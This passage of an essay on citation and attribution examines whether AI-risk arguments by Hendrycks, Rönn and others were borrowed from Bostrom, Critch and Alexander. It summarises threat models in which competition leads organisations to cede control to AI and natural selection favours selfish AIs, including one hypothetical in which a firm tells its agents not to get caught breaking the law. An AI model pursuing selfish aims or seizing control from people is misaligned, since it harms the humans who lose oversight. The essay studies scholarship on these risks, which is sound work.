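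The text of the 2022 paper is more informative than its references. An appendix describes eight hazards, including "enfeeblement", in which organisations "voluntarily cede control to AI systems in order to keep up". People then become economically irrelevant, have little reason to learn skills and lose control of the future. Hendrycks and Mazeika give no source for this passage, but they introduce all eight hazards as "commonplace concepts" in discussions of existential risk from AI.

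So Hendrycks already knew that competition might push organisations to hand control to AI, and he didn't claim the idea as his own. His 2023 paper adds the Darwinian claim that selection among the AIs themselves will favour selfish ones. He could have picked up one idea from other researchers and worked out the other alone, so each should be judged separately.

Other links are less informative because they are common in AI safety. Hendrycks and three co-authors thank Owain Evans, Mark Xu and Beth Barnes, who all worked on AI safety, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). In 2022 Hendrycks co-wrote a series of posts for LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where Critch's post had appeared the year before. Critch recalls that his first talk to Berkeley's computer science faculty included a diagram of the Earth drifting out of the conditions in which humans can exist. Hendrycks did his doctorate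 at Berkeley, but nothing shows that he heard the talk.

### Shared mistakes and unusual words

To work out which manuscripts of an old text derive from which, editors pay special attention to mistakes. Two copies may share a correct reading because both scribes copied accurately, but if they share an odd mistake, one scribe probably copied the other, or both copied the same faulty manuscript.

Mistakes in papers about AI could serve the same purpose. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has discovered new chemical weapons, but the study they cite used a different program. A later paper that repeated this mistake would very likely have drawn on theirs. The 2023 paper lists *The Selfish Gene* as a 2017 book by Richard Dawkins and Nicola Davis, although Davis wrote a study guide to it. Repeating that mistake would be weaker evidence of borrowing,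 because two authors could each copy the same faulty entry from a citation database.

A shared detail is stronger evidence of borrowing if it rarely appears in unconnected texts. Suppose half of the texts that borrow from an earlier one repeat a particular detail. If one in ten unconnected texts also contains it, finding it multiplies the odds of borrowing by 5; if only one in a thousand does, it multiplies them by 500. An initial 10% probability of borrowing would rise to about 36% in the first case and 98% in the second.

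The shared word "enfeeblement" is relatively weak evidence of borrowing. ARCHES has consecutive headings on "Economic displacement of humans" and "Human enfeeblement", and the 2022 paper discusses both subjects under "enfeeblement". The word is rare in everyday English, but Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) also has a section on it. Russell, Critch and Hendrycks were all at Berkeley, so Hendrycks could have picked up the word there without reading ARCHES.

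Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn in their 2022 paper that an accident in an automated retaliation system could start a major war, much as in one of Critch's stories from 2021. But fear of automated retaliation goes back to the Cold War, and they cite an article on automating nuclear command in the same paragraph.

*TASRA* provides an example of a decisive match, since its version of the production web opens with the same sentence as Critch's post. Hendrycks's overview of his 2023 argument contains no comparable match, nor does it include Bostrom's more unusual details, such as the hobbyists and the tax to protect them.

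### What both could have taken from biology

Two texts can also resemble each other because both drew on a third. Hendrycks takes his conditions for natural selection from Lewontin and part of his account of selfishness from Dawkins. He also relies on an equation that George Price published in 1970. If each new generation resembles the last perfectly, the equation is:

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and growth ÷ average growth

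In the earlier example, one of ten equal firms tells its agents not to get caught breaking the law. That firm has a trait value of 1 and the others have 0, so the average is 0.1. Over a year, the firm grows by a factor of 1.2 and its rivals by 1.1, so the average growth factor is 1.11. The covariance between trait value and growth is 0.12 − (0.1 × 1.11), or 0.009, and dividing by 1.11 gives about 0.008. The firm's share rises from 10% to 10.8%.

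Someone who knew this equation and expected companies to use AI agents with different rules could work out the core of the selection argument without reading Bostrom. Hendrycks lists applications of Darwinian reasoning to economics, culture, cosmology and quantum physics, so applying it to AI was a natural next step.

One of Hendrycks's examples suggests the same thing. To introduce selfish behaviour, he describes the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett opened a 2006 book about religion with the same parasite, and Hendrycks cites an earlier book by Dennett on evolution. He may have found the fluke elsewhere, but a reader of Dennett is more likely to think of it than a reader of Bostrom.

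Hendrycks's remedy looks more like Bostrom's. Bostrom wanted a singleton to control which traits succeed. Hendrycks proposes a "Leviathan", a group of AIs and people that together could stop any one AI from seizing control. But the name comes from Thomas Hobbes, and Hendrycks cites the philosopher Peter Railton for the idea. A Leviathan also differs from a singleton because, by Hendrycks's account, it works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined.

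Biology and political philosophy can therefore account for most of what the 2023 paper adds to the 2022 one, but they can't show what prompted Hendrycks to apply Darwinian reasoning to AI. A conversation with Critch or something he read by Bostrom could have prompted him without leaving any evidence.

### What Hendrycks says about earlier work

In an appendix, Hendrycks compares his view with earlier accounts of AI risk. In those accounts, as he describes them, the only AI that matters is in a leading laboratory's server room, and a fanatical optimiser destroys humanity. In his own account, many AIs compete and evolutionary forces gradually erode humanity's position.

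The comparison cites only two earlier works, a 2019 paper on how training can give an AI unintended goals and *Superintelligence*, which he cites for the example of an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. He objects that such an AI would do badly against rivals that don't share its obsession. He doesn't mention that chapter 11 of the book discusses competition among digital workers.

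This is modest evidence that Hendrycks didn't know the earlier selection arguments. If he had, he would have had good reason to mention them, because they support his view against the one he criticises. However, he describes only "much of the prior research" in this way and doesn't claim to be first. He also says that he wrote the paper in a simplified style for a wide audience, and he may have simplified its account of earlier research too. The previous year he had called enfeeblement commonplace, so he knew that not every earlier account was about a single AI.

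Interviews might fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) has a segment of about ten minutes on how thinking about AI risk has evolved, so it is a good place to look for names. Asking an author directly where an idea came from would be better, though even an honest answer can be wrong if the author has forgotten.

### Rönn and a reader who knew the ideas

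In *The Darwinian Trap* (2024), Kristian Rönn argues that evolution often rewards behaviour that leaves everyone worse off, and that this causes many of the biggest risks to humanity, including risks from AI. He also presented these ideas in a series of forum posts, beginning with "Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks" in August 2024.

Sebastian Schmidt commented that many concepts in Rönn's book seemed well known, especially in effective altruism and on LessWrong. In what he called a shallow summary, he suggested three contributions by Rönn: making "multipolar traps" the central concept, tracing existential risks back to them, and proposing to avoid them through global coordination based on value chains, the networks of businesses behind each product. Schmidt thought this proposal might be the most novel part.

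A reader who knows the older work will recognise its ideas whether the author borrowed or reinvented them, so the comment doesn't show which happened. It does limit what Rönn could claim later, because once a reader had told him the ideas were familiar, he had reason to look for their sources before writing about them again.

Other evidence makes reinvention unlikely. Rönn had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Scott Alexander used the phrase "multipolar traps" in *Meditations on Moloch*, which is stronger evidence against reinvention if Rönn chose the wording than if Schmidt did. LessWrong lists four of Rönn's posts under its Moloch tag, but the page doesn't show whether he or another user applied it. If Rönn did, he presumably knew of Alexander's essay and was happy for readers to make the connection.

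A forum tag helps only the forum's readers see whom to credit for the argument. If Rönn's notes or acknowledgements credit Alexander, Bostrom or Hanson for it, the book continues their work; otherwise, it counts as uncredited borrowing.

### Ideas too familiar to cite

Merton called it "obliteration by incorporation" when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source and eventually forget where it came from. Physicists use Newton's laws without citing Newton. An author who absorbs such an idea from colleagues hasn't reinvented it but may never have read the original work, so coders should record these cases separately.

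The enfeeblement passage looks like an example, because Hendrycks and Mazeika call the idea commonplace and cite nobody for it. Their definition of existential risk may show an earlier stage of the process, in which citations begin to pass from the original to later works. They cite Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and a volume that Bostrom co-edited, but not the 2002 article in which Bostrom introduced the term. They knew of the article, since they cite it elsewhere in the paper.

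"Moloch" is a less convincing example. LessWrong's page for the tag quotes Alexander's definition, credits him with attaching the name to the concept and reproduces part of the Ginsberg poem. The name is unusual enough that anyone who searches for it will soon find the essay. A 2024 post, "Who is Moloch?", also suggests that the name still needs explaining, which it wouldn't if everyone had absorbed the idea.

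Obliteration is more likely when writers drop the name and say only that competition forces people to sacrifice what they value, because nothing in that sentence points to Alexander. Using the name can also hide older sources. The description on the tag page doesn't mention Bostrom or Hanson, who both influenced Alexander, so readers may credit him without looking for earlier sources.

The posts could show whether writers credit Alexander less often than they used to. Someone could check whether each of the 25 posts with "Moloch" in the title, apart from Alexander's own essay, names or links to him. If nine out of ten early posts did so but only three out of ten recent ones, that would be good evidence of obliteration. If the share held steady, the name would still be preserving his credit.

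### Citations added out of courtesy

Authors sometimes cite work they didn't use. They may want to acknowledge a colleague, show that they know the field or satisfy a reviewer who asked for the reference. These citations can make a reinvention look like continuity, because a text that took nothing from Bostrom may still cite him.

Readers can often recognize a courtesy citation by its position. It tends to come in a group of references after a general remark, or in a survey of related work that the author could delete without changing the argument. The author doesn't return to it later. The early works that Kulveit and colleagues cite near the end of their 2025 paper fit this description, though the position of the citations alone can't show that these works had no influence.

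Hendrycks's 2023 paper numbers its references in order of appearance, and *Superintelligence* is number 86 of 87. It is first cited in the appendix, after the main argument is complete. Hendrycks explains the paperclip example there and disputes it, so the citation is more than a courtesy. A late first citation is a reason to read the passage closely, but it doesn't show on its own that the source was cited only as a courtesy.

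Drafts are better evidence. The preprint server arXiv keeps earlier versions of papers, and some conferences publish their reviews. If a paper's first version doesn't cite Bostrom and the second adds one sentence citing him without changing the argument, the argument probably didn't come from him. If a reviewer asked for the citation, that would explain why it was added. But the author could have known Bostrom's work all along and thought it unnecessary to cite, so this doesn't prove reinvention.

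### Which cases remain open

| Case | Settled or very likely | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell, production web | Critch reused his own story | Why they left out the 2021 post |
| Hendrycks, organisations handing control to AI | He had already met the idea and called it commonplace | Which text or conversation it came from |
| Hendrycks, selection among AIs | Biology could have supplied the reasoning | Whether Bostrom or Critch prompted him to apply it to AI |
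| Rönn | He had met the earlier ideas | Whether his book gives credit for them |
| Kulveit and colleagues | They knew the earlier line and cite it | Whether they took the displacement of cautious firms from it |
| Kasirzadeh | She knew *Existential Risks* and quotes it | Whether she noticed its argument about evolution |

None of these cases is a proven independent reinvention. Proof is hard to find because it requires showing that an author had not read or heard the earlier idea. Hendrycks's claim about selection among AIs is the best candidate, but a careful coder would mark it undecided because of his links to Critch and Bostrom. Marking every undecided case as a reinvention would make the selection argument seem to have more independent support than anyone has shown.
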